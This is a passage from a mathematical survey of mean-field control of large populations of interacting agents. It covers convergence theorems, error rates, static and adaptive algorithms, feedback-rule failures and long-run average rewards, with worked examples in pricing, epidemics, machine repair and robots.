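Near the end of the horizon, the company has little time to profit from new subscribers. If it charges the high price for the remaining s units of time, x decays exponentially and the company earns x(1 − e⁻ˢ), so p = 1 − e⁻ˢ. The complete rule in Gast and colleagues' paper is to charge the high price if x > 1/2 or x > 1 − e⁻ˢ, and the low price otherwise.

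To see where the 1/2 comes from, substitute α = 1 − x − dx/dt into the reward xα and integrate:

∫ xα dt = x(0)²/2 − x(T)²/2 + ∫ x(1 − x) dt

The last integrand is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Over a long horizon the company should therefore bring x to 1/2, hold it there, and let it fall only near the end. Starting from x = 1/2 with T = 5, the company holds x at 1/2 for 5 − ln 2 ≈ 4.31 time units and earns 1.08. It then charges the high price for the last ln 2 ≈ 0.69 time units and earns another 0.25, for a total of 1.33.

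However, the company cannot hold x exactly at 1/2 with only two prices. At x = 1/2 the share rises at rate 1/2 under the low price and falls at rate 1/2 under the high price. The company can only keep x close to 1/2 by switching between them:

| Prices, starting from x = 1/2 with T = 5 | Total reward |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 0.50 |
| Low, then high for the last 2.85 units | 0.89 |
| Switching about every 0.2 units, then high for the last 0.69 | 1.32 |
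| Supremum | 1.33 |

Faster switching brings the total as close to 1.33 as the company likes, but no control attains it. The reward is strictly concave in the path of x, so even if the company could mix the two prices in any proportion, only one path would earn the maximum. That path stays at x = 1/2 for 4.31 units, which requires α = 1/2. An optimal control would exist if the company could charge a price of 1/2 and half the customers who reconsidered at that price subscribed.

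Gast and colleagues point out that this can happen in general, because a limit of piecewise Lipschitz controls need not be piecewise Lipschitz. Their assumptions therefore guarantee only that the limit problem has ε-optimal controls.

A company with finitely many customers has an optimal policy, and the threshold rule shows how little it loses from having only two prices. Suppose N is even and x starts at 1/2. The rule sets the low price until one more customer subscribes, then the high price until one leaves, and then repeats. Before the final phase, x is always either 1/2 or 1/2 + 1/N, and the company switches prices each time x changes, without planning the times in advance.

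As N grows, the threshold rule leads to a differential equation whose right-hand side jumps at x = 1/2, so the usual theorems do not cover it. In *Markov chains with discontinuous drifts have differential inclusion limits*, Gast and Gaujal replace the rate at the jump with the whole range between its one-sided limits, here from −1/2 to 1/2. This range contains 0, so the constant path x = 1/2 is a solution. It is the only solution starting at 1/2 because the drift satisfies a one-sided Lipschitz condition, (x − y)(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ L(x − y)² for some constant L. Under this condition, they prove that the finite system converges to the solution, with an explicit error bound. Without such a condition, several solutions may exist, and a feedback rule taken from the limit can fail, as the next section explains.

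### The convergence theorem

Let V_N(μ) be the optimal value for N objects and v(μ) the optimal value of the limit problem, both over the horizon T. Gast and colleagues prove that if the starting distributions μ_N converge to μ, then

V_N(μ_N) → v(μ)

A control that is optimal in the limit is provably asymptotically optimal for N objects. If no optimal control exists, the planner can use an ε-optimal one, whose loss for large N is at most slightly more than ε.

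The proof compares the finite system with the limit through two auxiliary systems. In the first, the planner takes an ε-optimal control α from the limit problem and applies the action α(kI(N)) at step k of the finite system, whatever the current distribution is. The noise averages out as N grows, so the value of this policy converges to the value of α in the limit, which is at least v(μ) − ε. Since the policy's value is at most V_N, V_N is at least about v(μ) − ε for large N.

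The second auxiliary system gives the opposite inequality. Suppose the N objects run under any policy π, and we record the controller's actions. We then solve the differential equation starting from μ, applying the same actions at the same times. Each recording is a function of time, so its value in the limit problem is at most v(μ), and so is the average value over all recordings. Gast and colleagues show that the value of π differs from this average by at most B, which tends to zero and does not depend on π. The value of any policy for the N objects is therefore at most v(μ) + B.

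With the recording, π need not be continuous. Suppose π sets the high price when x > 1/2 and the low price otherwise. If the finite company has x = 0.501 and the limit has x = 0.499, applying π to each would give different prices, but with the recording both use the high price. The two systems then differ only in their noise and in the effect of earlier differences between their distributions.

The theorem implies that, for large N, a schedule of actions fixed at the start does as well as a policy that observes μ at every step. The theorem also holds for an infinite horizon with discounting, but Gast and colleagues do not extend it to long-run average rewards, for which convergence can fail.

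### How large the error is

The two paths can differ because the starting distributions may not match, the drift for finite N may not be exactly I(N) f, and each step adds noise. The proof uses the mean square of the accumulated noise to bound it. This mean square is of order 1/N when I(N) = 1/N, so the noise exceeds a level η with probability at most of order 1/(Nη²). If L is the Lipschitz constant of the rescaled drift F_N/I(N), any difference between the paths grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over the horizon.

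On the runs where the noise stays below η, the loss in value is at most of order η. On the others it may be as large as the whole reward, but these runs have probability of order 1/(Nη²). The total error is therefore of order

η + 1/(Nη²)

and choosing η = N^(−1/3) makes both terms of order N^(−1/3). If instead about √N objects change at each step, then I(N) = 1/√N and the same formulas give only N^(−1/6).

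The constants are very large even in the pricing example. With T = 5, L = 1 and the same starting distribution for both systems, Gast and colleagues' formula for B gives about 455/N^(1/3). For a hundred customers the bound is 98, although the total reward can never exceed 5. The company would need about 10¹¹ customers to reduce the bound to 0.1, and doubling the horizon to T = 10 would multiply the bound by about 35.

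The actual error is small. Suppose a company with a hundred customers starts from x = 1/2, alternates the two prices at every step and charges the high price for the last 70 of its 500 steps. It earns 1.333 on average, compared with 1.327 in the limit. If it instead follows the threshold rule until those last 70 steps, it earns about 1.338. The formula greatly overestimates the error because it allows for differences between paths growing at rate L, whereas under any fixed schedule of prices, two paths of dx/dt = 1 − x − α move closer together.

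The exponent 1/3 comes from the method of proof. Bounding the expected size of the noise directly, instead of the probability that it is large, gives a rate of 1/√N. *Optimal control of Markov jump processes* (Zhang, Hartmann and von Kleist, 2015) does this for systems such as chemical reactions, with controls that can change only at fixed times. The constants in its bounds still grow exponentially with the horizon. The paper also proves that the best open-loop policy for the limit is asymptotically optimal among all feedback policies.

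Cecchin obtains the bound C/√N by a different method, without convexity. When one agent moves from state i to state j, the finite Bellman equation contains the difference

N [ V_N(μ with one agent moved from i to j) − V_N(μ) ]

The HJB equation has a derivative where the finite problem has a finite difference. The finite problem is therefore a numerical approximation of the HJB equation on a grid of spacing 1/N, and known methods for such approximations give the convergence rate. *Quantitative convergence for mean field control with common noise* (2024) describes this rate as sharp. Rates took longer to establish for agents that diffuse through a continuous space. *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control* (2026) treats the sharp rate for this case, with one dimension as an exception.

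Cecchin also cites a faster rate of C/N, which Kolokoltsov proved for costs and transition rates with Lipschitz derivatives. Kolokoltsov's planner fixes the controls in advance. The example of the two file formats shows that this can make a finite population worse off, contrary to Cecchin's argument. Suppose the population starts evenly split, each person switches format at random at rate 1 until time 1, and the planner can promote a format only between times 1 and 2. (The change at time 1 can be made gradual without affecting the argument.) By time 1, chance has put one format ahead by a margin of order 1/√N. A planner who sees which format is ahead and promotes it gains about 0.37/√N over the limit value of 0.40. A planner who chose a format in advance will half the time promote the one that is behind, and ends up within order 1/N of the limit. The faster rate therefore holds for controls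 fixed in advance, but for planners who observe the population, 1/√N is the best possible rate in general, even when the rewards are smooth.

### Static and adaptive algorithms

Gast and colleagues turn the theorem into two algorithms. The static one has three steps:

1. Compute the limiting drift f from the transition probabilities.
2. Solve the HJB equation, and follow its solution from the starting distribution to obtain a control α(t) for the whole horizon.
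3. At step k, apply α(kI(N)).

The convergence theorem covers this algorithm, which uses only the starting distribution and so cannot correct for chance.

At every step, the adaptive algorithm observes μ, re-solves the limit problem from μ for the remaining time, and applies only the first action of the new solution. With a hundred people and two file formats, the static algorithm gets a reward of about 0.41 and the adaptive one about 0.44, because it waits to observe which format is ahead. Gast and colleagues expect such corrections to help in practice, especially for small N, but they do not prove that the adaptive algorithm is asymptotically optimal. The best action may jump as μ changes, so the resulting policy may be discontinuous. Small losses could also add up over the T/I(N) times the algorithm re-solves the problem.

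A planner who re-solves only a fixed number of times, say at ten equally spaced moments, avoids the second difficulty. Between these moments the planner follows a fixed schedule, so the bound B applies. The optimal value u is Lipschitz in μ, so a small error in the distribution at the end of one period causes only a small loss in the next. The number of these losses stays at ten as N grows, and each tends to zero, so the policy is asymptotically optimal. It also still lets the planner correct for random fluctuations.

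*Model predictive control is almost optimal for restless bandits* (Gast and Narasimha, 2024) later proved that re-solving at every step is asymptotically optimal in a different model. The planner controls N identical processes and may activate at most a fixed share of them at each step. The processes affect each other only through this limit. Time is discrete, and the objective is the long-run average reward. At each step the planner solves a linear program for the next τ steps and carries out the first action, rounding at random where the solution includes a fraction of a process.

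They prove that, for large enough τ, the loss is of order 1/√N plus a small term that shrinks as τ grows. They assume that two processes in any two states can reach a common state within a fixed number of steps, even if the planner never activates one of them. Under a further stability condition, the part of the loss that depends on N falls exponentially in N. In their experiments, τ = 10 is enough for most problems. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also uses a deterministic limit problem to build policies that respond to the current state, and proves them asymptotically optimal under a condition on the limit's trajectories.

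Zhang and colleagues propose a hybrid policy for populations of moderate size. It starts from the optimal control of the differential equation and corrects it for noise, using only a part of the state space that it selects as it runs. The planner therefore does not have to solve the Bellman equation for every state.

### A numerical test on an infection model

Gast and colleagues test the static algorithm on a standard model of infection in a wireless network. Each node is susceptible, infected, recovered or dead. The controller is the attacker, so the optimum describes the worst case for the network's operator. At each moment the attacker chooses the rate v, between 0 and 1, at which infected nodes die. A dead node counts as damage but no longer infects others. The attacker maximises

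(share of dead nodes at time T) + (average over time of the squared share of infected nodes)

The horizon is T = 10, the infection rate is 0.6, and susceptible and infected nodes each recover at rate 0.1. Earlier work on the differential equation showed that the optimal control switches once, from v = 0 to the maximum rate. With these parameters, it switches at time 4.9.

The test networks are small enough for Gast and colleagues to compute the true optimum by working backwards from the final time. They compare it with the limit value and with the value of the limit's control applied to the finite network. All three are very close from N = 10 onwards, with values near 0.49 in the plots for 10 to 70 nodes. The limit's control does more than 20% better than the best constant rate, even though they recompute that rate for each N, and the constant rate does not improve as N grows.

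In this test the finite optimum is slightly above the limit value. Gast and colleagues report that the order reverses when the objective gives more weight to dead nodes, so the limit value is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The agreement at N = 10 is much better than the theoretical bound suggests, but the test covers only one model with four states. Gast and colleagues say that other experiments, with many different parameters, gave similarly fast convergence. A single switch is also optimal in the limit problem studied in *A Mean-field Approach for Controlling Singularly Perturbed Multi-population SIS Epidemics* (2019), which involves several populations and two time scales. The error bound in that paper is of order 1/log n for n individuals, so going from a thousand individuals to a million only halves the bound.

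### What the limit saves in computation

With a hundred customers, the company's finite problem has 500 steps and x has 101 possible values, so a computer can solve the Bellman equation immediately. With a million customers, there are about 5 × 10¹² combinations of step and x value, but the limit has a formula that does not involve N.

The saving matters more in Gast and colleagues' third example, a volunteer computing system in which people lend their idle machines. A broker receives jobs from users and divides them among C clusters of machines. Each machine can queue up to J jobs, and may break down and lose them. The goal is to keep the queues short and lose few jobs. Gast and colleagues cite earlier work that could not solve the exact problem for more than ten processors.

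The limit problem tracks only the share of machines in each cluster that have each queue length or are broken, and the share of users who are active. This takes about (J + 2)C equations, however many machines there are. With three clusters and queues of up to ten jobs, there are 36 equations for the machines and one for the users.

Solving the HJB equation on a grid for every distribution would still be impossible, because even ten points in each of some thirty dimensions would give about 10³⁰ grid points.

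The static algorithm uses only the best control from one starting distribution, so it does not need the whole solution. A planner can look for this control with Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy along its path. In the infection model, these conditions reduce the search to a single number, the switching time. For the broker, the planner would have to solve the 37 equations forwards in time together with 37 equations for the marginal values backwards from T. The conditions are not always sufficient, so without convexity the planner may find a control that is only locally optimal.

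## Agents in continuous time: when a feedback rule from the limit fails

Gast and colleagues obtain a differential equation by shortening the time step as the population grows, and their controller chooses one action for everyone. Bäuerle and Höfer (2023), in *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models*, start in continuous time and let each agent take its own action. They show that a planner can apply an optimal control of the limit to a large finite population as a fixed schedule, but the same control can fail as a feedback rule.

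### Agents that jump at random moments

There are N agents with a finite state set S and a compact action set A. An agent in state i that takes action a jumps to state j at rate q(j | i, a, μ), so it makes this jump within a short time h with probability of about h·q(j | i, a, μ). No two agents jump at the same moment, and each jump moves a mass of 1/N. The controller sees the whole population and maximises the average over agents of

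E ∫ e^(−ρt) r(xₜ, aₜ, μₜ) dt

The discount rate ρ replaces the discount factor β, and one unit of time now multiplies rewards by e^(−ρ). Bäuerle and Höfer assume that:

- the jump rates are bounded, and continuous in a and μ;
- the reward r(i, a, μ) is continuous in a, and the product μ(i) r(i, a, μ) is continuous in μ.

The second condition allows an agent's reward to grow without bound as its state empties, as long as the total for that state stays continuous. (The paper states continuity in a and in μ separately, but its proofs need joint continuity. The two are equivalent when A is finite.)

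In this model, all agents in state i can use the same randomised action αⁱ without loss of optimality. For each N, the distribution-level problem then has finitely many states and an optimal stationary policy.

### The deterministic control problem

The share of agents in state j at time t is its starting value plus the accumulated expected flow plus noise:

μₜ(j) = μ₀(j) + ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ μₛ(i) ∫ q(j | i, a, μₛ) αⁱₛ(da) ds + Mₜ(j)

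Here q(i | i, a, μ) is minus the total rate of leaving i. If q_max bounds the rates, the population makes at most N q_max t jumps on average by time t, and each changes the share by at most 1/N. The mean square of the noise is therefore at most q_max t/N. As N grows, the noise vanishes and leaves a differential equation, the state equation. The limit problem is to choose αₜ to maximise the discounted reward along the solution of this equation.

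The controls must also have a limit as N grows, but a controller may switch actions faster and faster, like the company in the previous section that alternated between two prices. Bäuerle and Höfer handle this with the Young topology, which treats two controls as close if they give similar averages over time. Alternating between two actions faster and faster then converges to taking each with probability one half. The set of controls is compact in this topology, so every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence.

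This approach excludes rewards and rates that depend on the distribution of actions. In the left-right example, a population that alternates between everyone going left and everyone going right earns 0, but the limit of ever faster alternation is an even split, which earns 1.

Bäuerle and Höfer cite a classical theorem of Filippov and Cesari for the existence of an optimal control. The theorem requires compact actions, bounded paths and a convexity condition. For each μ, every action's drift is paired with all numbers no larger than that action's reward, and the set of all these pairs must be convex. The company with two prices, which had no optimal control, fails this condition because it cannot produce drifts between those of its two prices. Randomised actions satisfy the condition because the drift and the reward are both linear in the action probabilities. With randomised actions, the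 continuity conditions above are enough for existence, although Bäuerle and Höfer say that additional assumptions are needed.

### Carrying the control back as a schedule

Let V be the optimal value of the limit problem. If the starting distributions converge, no sequence of policies for the finite populations can have a limiting value above V. To reach V, the planner computes an optimal control αₜ for the limit problem, and every agent in state i at time t uses αⁱₜ, whatever the actual distribution is. Bäuerle and Höfer prove that the value of this schedule converges to V, provided the state equation under α has only one solution.

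Their example of what can go wrong has two states and no control. Agents move only from state 2 to state 1, each at rate x^(1/3)/(1 − x), where x is the share in state 1, and the rate stays constant above x = 0.99. Up to that point, the state equation is dx/dt = x^(1/3). Starting from x = 0, it has two solutions, x = 0 and x = (2t/3)^(3/2), and the second reaches 0.99 at time 1.49. If all N agents start in state 2, nobody ever moves. If one of them starts in state 1, the others initially leave state 2 at a total rate of N^(2/3), or 464 per unit of time for 10,000 agents, and the population follows the second solution. The limit problem allows the second solution, so if being in state 1 earns a reward, a population that starts entirely in state 2 never attains the limit problem's value.

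The solution is unique if the rates are Lipschitz in μ. If the rewards are also Lipschitz and the starting distribution is within order 1/√N of its limit, the schedule's value over a finite horizon is within C/√N of V. The theorem covers only the schedule, but its proof extends to any policy if we put the policy's recorded actions into the state equation, as Gast and colleagues do. The optimal value for N agents therefore converges at the same rate.

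The planner does not have to adjust the actions continuously and can instead update them whenever an agent or the planned control jumps. Höfer's later dissertation, also called *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models* (2026), adds a condition missing from the paper, that the gaps between updates shrink to zero as N grows. Agents' jumps alone don't guarantee this, because they prompt no updates while nobody is moving.

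### Two ways to prove convergence

Cecchin's proof with viscosity solutions covers a finite horizon and requires Lipschitz rates and costs. Bäuerle and Höfer need only continuity for their upper bound, and they cover finite and infinite horizons with the same argument.

The advantage is smaller than it first appears, because showing that a schedule attains the bound requires a unique solution of the state equation, and the general condition given for uniqueness is again that the rates be Lipschitz. The rewards need only be continuous, though the 1/√N rate requires them to be Lipschitz too. Cecchin's method also describes the value from every starting distribution. Under convexity assumptions, it shows that the optimal paths of the N-agent system converge to a single limiting path. The compactness argument gives no such result for optimal policies, because different subsequences may have different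 limits.

### Finding the control with the maximum principle

Bäuerle and Höfer apply Pontryagin's maximum principle to a company that has to decide when to repair its machines. A working machine earns 2 per unit of time and breaks down at rate 1. A broken machine under repair returns to work at rate 2. Repairing a share u of the broken machines costs u per unit of time, averaged over all the company's machines, however many are broken. All machines start in working order, the horizon is T = 4, and there is no discounting. If w is the share of machines that work, the company maximises

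∫ (2w − u) dt, where dw/dt = 2u(1 − w) − w

The principle introduces a price p(t), the value of a small increase in w at time t, and combines the current reward with the value of the drift in the Hamiltonian:

H = 2w − u + p [2u(1 − w) − w]

An optimal control must maximise H over u at every moment, and the price must satisfy

dp/dt = −∂H/∂w = −2 + p(1 + 2u), with p(T) = 0

The coefficient of u in H is 2p(1 − w) − 1, so the company should repair everything when this is positive and nothing when it is negative. Near T, p is close to zero, so repairs are not worth their cost. Solving for p backwards from T with u = 0 gives p = 2(1 − e^(−(T − t))).

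If the coefficient stays at zero for a while, the maximisation does not determine u, but the two differential equations do. Holding w and p constant requires u = w/(2(1 − w)) and p(1 + 2u) = 2. Together with 2p(1 − w) = 1, these give w = 1/2, u = 1/2 and p = 1. The price falls to 1 exactly ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units before the end, and without repairs w takes the same time to fall from 1 to 1/2. The candidate is therefore:

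| Time | Share of broken machines under repair | Share working | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.69 | 0 | falls from 1 to 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 to 3.31 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.31 |
| 3.31 to 4 | 0 | falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | 0.50 |

The total is 7/2 − ln 2 ≈ 2.81. (The paper prints 3.46, which is what this schedule would earn if the cost were proportional to the number of machines under repair.)

The principle's conditions are not always sufficient, so we still have to confirm that the candidate is optimal. We can do this by eliminating u. If the starting share is below 1, the total reward becomes the integral of 2w − w/(2(1 − w)), plus terms that depend only on the first and last values of w. The integrand is concave and largest at w = 1/2, and the term that depends on the last value makes it worthwhile to let w fall at the end.

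With N machines, this schedule earns exactly 2.81 on average for every N, because the drift and the reward are linear in w. The general error bound is far more pessimistic. With the constants in Höfer's proof it comes to about 2 × 10⁷/√N. For an infinite horizon, Höfer proves the 1/√N rate only if

ρ > ½ |S| (L + 2q_max)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the rates. For the machines this means ρ > 4, but the company stops repairing anything once ρ exceeds 3, so the theorem covers none of the cases where repairs are worthwhile.

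The same method explains the single switch in the infection model of the previous section. A dead node is worth 1 to the attacker, who should therefore kill infected nodes when an infected node is worth less than 1. Höfer shows that the value of an infected node can cross 1 only once, from above. In the example, with a tenth of the nodes infected at the start, the attacker switches to killing at time 6.26 out of 10, and the optimal value is 0.383.

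When there is no formula for the optimal control, a planner can use a forward-backward sweep. The planner guesses a control, solves the state equation forwards and the adjoint equation backwards, updates the control by maximising H, and repeats until the control stops changing. Höfer uses this method to choose hunting rates for black bears in a park and a forest, to keep them out of urban areas. The model requires a fixed N, so dead and unborn bears are held in a reserve state, and a birth moves a bear from there into the park or the forest. The same approach works for other populations of changing size as long as the reserve does not run out.

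### A priority rule that fails for every N

A planner who has solved the limit problem may prefer to express the solution as a feedback rule α(μ), which can correct for chance. Bäuerle and Höfer show the danger with an example adapted from queueing networks. Agents pass through one of two lines of states, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 or 5 → 6 → 7 → 8, and stay in the last state. States 2 and 7 share one resource, and states 3 and 6 share another. The planner chooses the shares a and b, both between 0 and 1:

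| State | Rate at which each agent leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6a |
| 7 | 1.5(1 − a) |
| 6 | 6b |
| 3 | 1.5(1 − b) |

Of 1,400 agents, 500 start in each of states 1 and 5, and 100 in each of states 2, 3, 6 and 7. The planner wants agents to reach the last states quickly. States 3 and 7 have the highest cost once they hold at least 0.01% of the population. This suggests a priority rule in which state 3 gets all of the resource it shares with state 6 as long as state 3 holds at least 0.01% of the population. State 7 has the same priority over state 2.

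In the limit, states 3 and 7 empty at the same speed and both reach 0.01% at time 4.4. The planner can then hold them at that level by admitting exactly as many agents as leave.

A finite population cannot do this. Among 1,400 agents, 0.01% is 0.14 of an agent, so a single agent in state 3 is enough to block state 6. Suppose state 7 empties first, typically around time 3. State 2 then gets its whole resource, and its 575 or so agents move quickly into state 3. As long as any of them remain there, state 6 is blocked, so no agent reaches state 7 to take the resource back from state 2. Within a third of a unit of time, state 3 holds about a quarter of the population, compared with 0.01% in the limit. The agents in state 6 wait about five units of time. In Bäuerle and Höfer's simulation, the priority rule blocks one line in this way, while a run with the time-dependent control stays close to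 the limit.

A larger population has the same problem. With 10⁸ agents, the threshold is 10,000 agents, but one of the two states still falls below it first by chance, and the rush follows. Each state is first in about half of all runs, and no run follows the symmetric path of the limit.

Bäuerle and Höfer give no figures for the costs and do not prove that the priority rule is optimal in the limit. Holding state 3 at 0.01% lets only 0.015% of the population through per unit of time, so whether the rule is optimal depends on the cost of waiting in states 2 and 6. They show that the paths fail to converge in their example, but do not measure the loss.

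### Why the jump matters

The priority rule is discontinuous at the threshold, and the drift there amplifies small differences. If state 7 is slightly below the threshold and state 3 slightly above it, state 3 fills up and the gap between them grows. The state equation under this rule therefore has several solutions starting from the threshold: both states can stay at 0.01%, or either line can go first. In a finite population, random noise determines which of these happens.

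A jump is less dangerous if the drift on both sides leads back to it. In Höfer's infinite-horizon version of the repair problem with ρ = 1, the company should repair everything when fewer than 36% of its machines work and nothing when more do. At exactly 36%, it should repair 28% of the broken machines. A company with finitely many machines that follows this rule hovers around 36% and repairs everything about 28% of the time. Because the cost is proportional to u, alternating costs the same as steady repair.

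When holding still is cheaper than alternating, a feedback rule can fail even though the population stays where it should. Suppose robots divide between two sides of a building. Each robot can cross at any rate up to 1, at a cost equal to the rate, and every robot also incurs a cost equal to the imbalance d, the distance of either side's share from one half. With ρ = 0.1, the optimal rule in the limit is for robots on the fuller side to cross at rate 1 until the sides are equal, and then for everyone to stop. Under this rule the crossing cost per unit of time equals the speed at which d falls, so the total cost is

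d(0) + 0.9 ∫ e^(−0.1t) d(t) dt

This is smallest when d falls as fast as possible. Crossings from the emptier side only add cost, so the rule is optimal from every starting distribution.

An odd number of robots can never divide equally. With 51 on one side and 50 on the other, the 51 try to cross. As soon as one succeeds, the other side has 51 robots, and they start trying to cross back. If the robots start as evenly divided as possible, the total costs are:

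| Robots | Feedback rule | Never crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,001 | 5.00 | 0.0005 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The rule loses about 5 however many robots there are, although d is never more than 1/(2N).

### Detecting the failure and avoiding it

A planner can detect such a failure by simulating the feedback rule and the schedule for several values of N. With Lipschitz rates, quadrupling N roughly halves the schedule's typical distance from the limit path, whereas under the priority rule the distance does not shrink. The planner should look at single runs, because the two lines look alike in an average over many runs, which hides the blocking. The planner should also compare rewards, since the robots' distribution looks almost perfect while their cost is far too high.

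The simplest remedy is to use the time-dependent control, which the convergence theorem covers. Under this control, robots that start almost evenly divided never cross. To correct for chance as well, the planner can re-solve the limit problem at a fixed number of times, as described in the previous section.

Höfer proves that an optimal feedback rule from the limit is asymptotically optimal if it is continuous in μ and the state equation under it has a unique solution. Over a finite horizon, it is enough for a planner to check both conditions near the optimal path, because the probability that a population strays more than any fixed distance from the path tends to zero as N grows. A jump in the rule is harmless if the path only crosses it and the drift on both sides carries the population across in the same direction.

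If the path runs along a jump in the feedback rule, the planner can smooth the rule. For example, robots on the fuller side could cross at rate 20d, up to the maximum of 1, so that the rate falls as the sides become equal. The total cost then falls from 5.10 to 0.55 for 101 robots, and from 5.00 to 0.0055 for 10,001.

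## Optimising the long-run average reward

A planner who discounts rewards has to choose β, and there may be no natural choice for a system that runs all day. If robots make one decision per second and β = 0.99, a reward one minute away is weighted at 55% of an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away at 0.2%. The planner can instead maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited horizon. The theory is harder than with discounting, but when the reward depends only on the distribution μ, the planner can often find an optimal policy by solving a static problem and then designing a suitable random walk.

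### What changes without discounting

For the infinite population, Bäuerle defines the average reward of a policy started from μ₀ = μ as

G(μ) = lim inf (1/n) E[ r̃(μ₀, Q₀) + … + r̃(μₙ₋₁, Qₙ₋₁) ] as n → ∞

The lower limit covers policies whose averages never settle down.

*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) points out that the long-run average reward ignores everything that happens in a finite period. The rover in the existence section earns x by drilling at position x. Going straight to position 1 and drilling there gives an average of 1, but so does idling for a million steps first. Blackwell optimality, a stricter criterion, rules out such idling because it requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

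*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) describes two further complications. First, the average reward can jump when the policy changes slightly. If a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, the average is 1 when the operator never breaks it, but 0 when the operator breaks it with probability 0.0001 per step. Second, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, so the existence proof for discounted problems fails. The same difficulty arises in games, where *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses extra assumptions to guarantee that the agents' behaviour settles into a long-run pattern.

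### Letting the discount factor tend to 1

Bäuerle uses the vanishing-discount argument, which solves the discounted problem for each β and then lets β tend to 1. The optimal discounted value, now written J^β, usually grows without bound in the process. Bäuerle therefore fixes a reference distribution ν and works with

h^β(μ) = J^β(μ) − J^β(ν) and ρ(β) = (1 − β) J^β(ν)

The relative value h^β(μ) is the advantage of starting from μ instead of ν, and ρ(β) is the value from ν expressed as a reward per step. For a population of rovers with average position m, J^β = m + β/(1 − β). If ν puts every rover at 0, then h^β = m and ρ(β) = β. As β tends to 1, the relative value therefore stays constant and ρ(β) tends to 1, the best average reward.

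The argument needs one assumption beyond those for the discounted limit problem:

- A4: there are constants L and β₀ < 1 and a function M such that M(μ) ≤ h^β(μ) ≤ L for every μ and every β ≥ β₀.

A4 means that the advantage of a good start is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the discount factor β. It fails when the start has permanent consequences. In the three-state example at the beginning, state 2 gives a reward of 1 in every period and state 3 gives −1, so their values differ by 2/(1 − β), which grows without bound as β approaches 1.

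Subtracting βJ^β(ν) from both sides of the discounted Bellman equation gives

ρ(β) + h^β(μ) = max over Q of { r̃(μ, Q) + β E[h^β(μ′)] }

Bäuerle then takes upper limits as β tends to 1. Let ρ be the largest limit of ρ(β), and let h(μ) be the largest limit of h^β at distributions approaching μ, along a sequence of discount factors for which ρ(β) tends to ρ. Upper limits preserve only one direction of the equation, which leaves the average-reward optimality inequality:

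ρ + h(μ) ≤ max over Q of { r̃(μ, Q) + E[h(μ′)] }

The inequality in this one direction is enough to give an optimal policy. Let φ* be a stationary policy that chooses a maximising Q for each μ. Applying the inequality n times shows that φ* earns at least nρ + h(μ) − L over n steps, so its average reward is at least ρ. No policy does better, because a policy's average reward is at most the lower limit of (1 − β) times its discounted value, and that limit is at most ρ. So φ* is optimal, and the optimal average reward is ρ from every starting distribution.

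Bäuerle also shows that some optimal policy is a limit of discounted-optimal decisions at nearby distributions. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) gives similar results for general problems with one decision maker. In continuous time, *Ergodic control of McKean-Vlasov systems on the Wasserstein space* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the optimal long-run average does not depend on the starting distribution.

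### Returning to finitely many agents and β below 1

The policy φ* is also useful to a planner who discounts future rewards. Bäuerle proves that for any ε > 0 and any starting distribution, φ* is ε-optimal in the discounted limit problem once β is close enough to 1. With enough agents, the finite-population policies built from φ* are also ε-optimal in the discounted N-agent problem. This double approximation lets the planner replace a discounted problem for N agents with an undiscounted one for infinitely many.

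For the limit problem, ε is the relative gap mentioned in the first section, while for N agents Bäuerle multiplies the shortfall by 1 − β. With β = 0.999, a rescaled gap of 0.01 allows a loss of 10 in total discounted reward. The relative gap also depends on the constant Bäuerle adds to make all rewards positive, since a larger constant gives the same policy a smaller gap.

The result gives no rate, and Bäuerle leaves open how β should depend on N. The planner must fix β first and then choose N, as in the proof, although the printed statement suggests that one N works for all larger β. In the earlier example, agents occupy states 0 and 1, their imbalance doubles at each step, and the reward is highest for an even split. Suppose they also have a second action that sends an agent to either state with probability one half. Both actions keep an evenly split infinite population evenly split, so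 always using the first one is optimal in the limit. But if ten thousand agents always use the first action, they typically all end up in the same state within ten steps and earn nothing afterwards. With β = 0.99, they lose about 90% of what the second action would have earned. Adding agents only delays the collapse, so for any fixed N the loss approaches 100% of the attainable value as β tends to 1, apart from a term of order 1/√N.

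### Conditions that a planner can check

A4 concerns the optimal value, which the planner does not know in advance. Bayraktar and Kara replace it with conditions on the costs and transitions themselves. They assume compact state and action sets, a cost with Lipschitz constant K_c, and a transition function that satisfies

|T(x, a, μ, noise) − T(x′, a′, μ′, noise)| ≤ K_f ( |x − x′| + |a − a′| + W(μ, μ′) ), with 2K_f < 1

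If two populations take matching actions and receive the same noise, the distance between them after each step is at most 2K_f times what it was before. The relative values then satisfy

|h^β(μ)| ≤ 2K_c W(μ, ν) / (1 − 2K_f β)

which stays bounded as β tends to 1. This is the condition 2Kβ < 1 from the earlier section on convergence rates, with β replaced by 1.

Under the stronger assumption, Bayraktar and Kara prove more than Bäuerle does. They obtain an optimality equation instead of an inequality, both for every finite N and for the limit, and they show that the optimal average cost for N agents converges to that of the limit problem. They also show that the planner can reverse Bäuerle's approach by solving the discounted limit problem with β near 1 and using its policy for the average-cost problem. For large enough N, agents who sample their actions from this policy have an average cost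 within ε of the team's optimum over the infinite horizon. They give no rate either.

The condition excludes many simple models. If agents can stay where they are, two agents who both do so remain as far apart as before, so K_f is at least 1.

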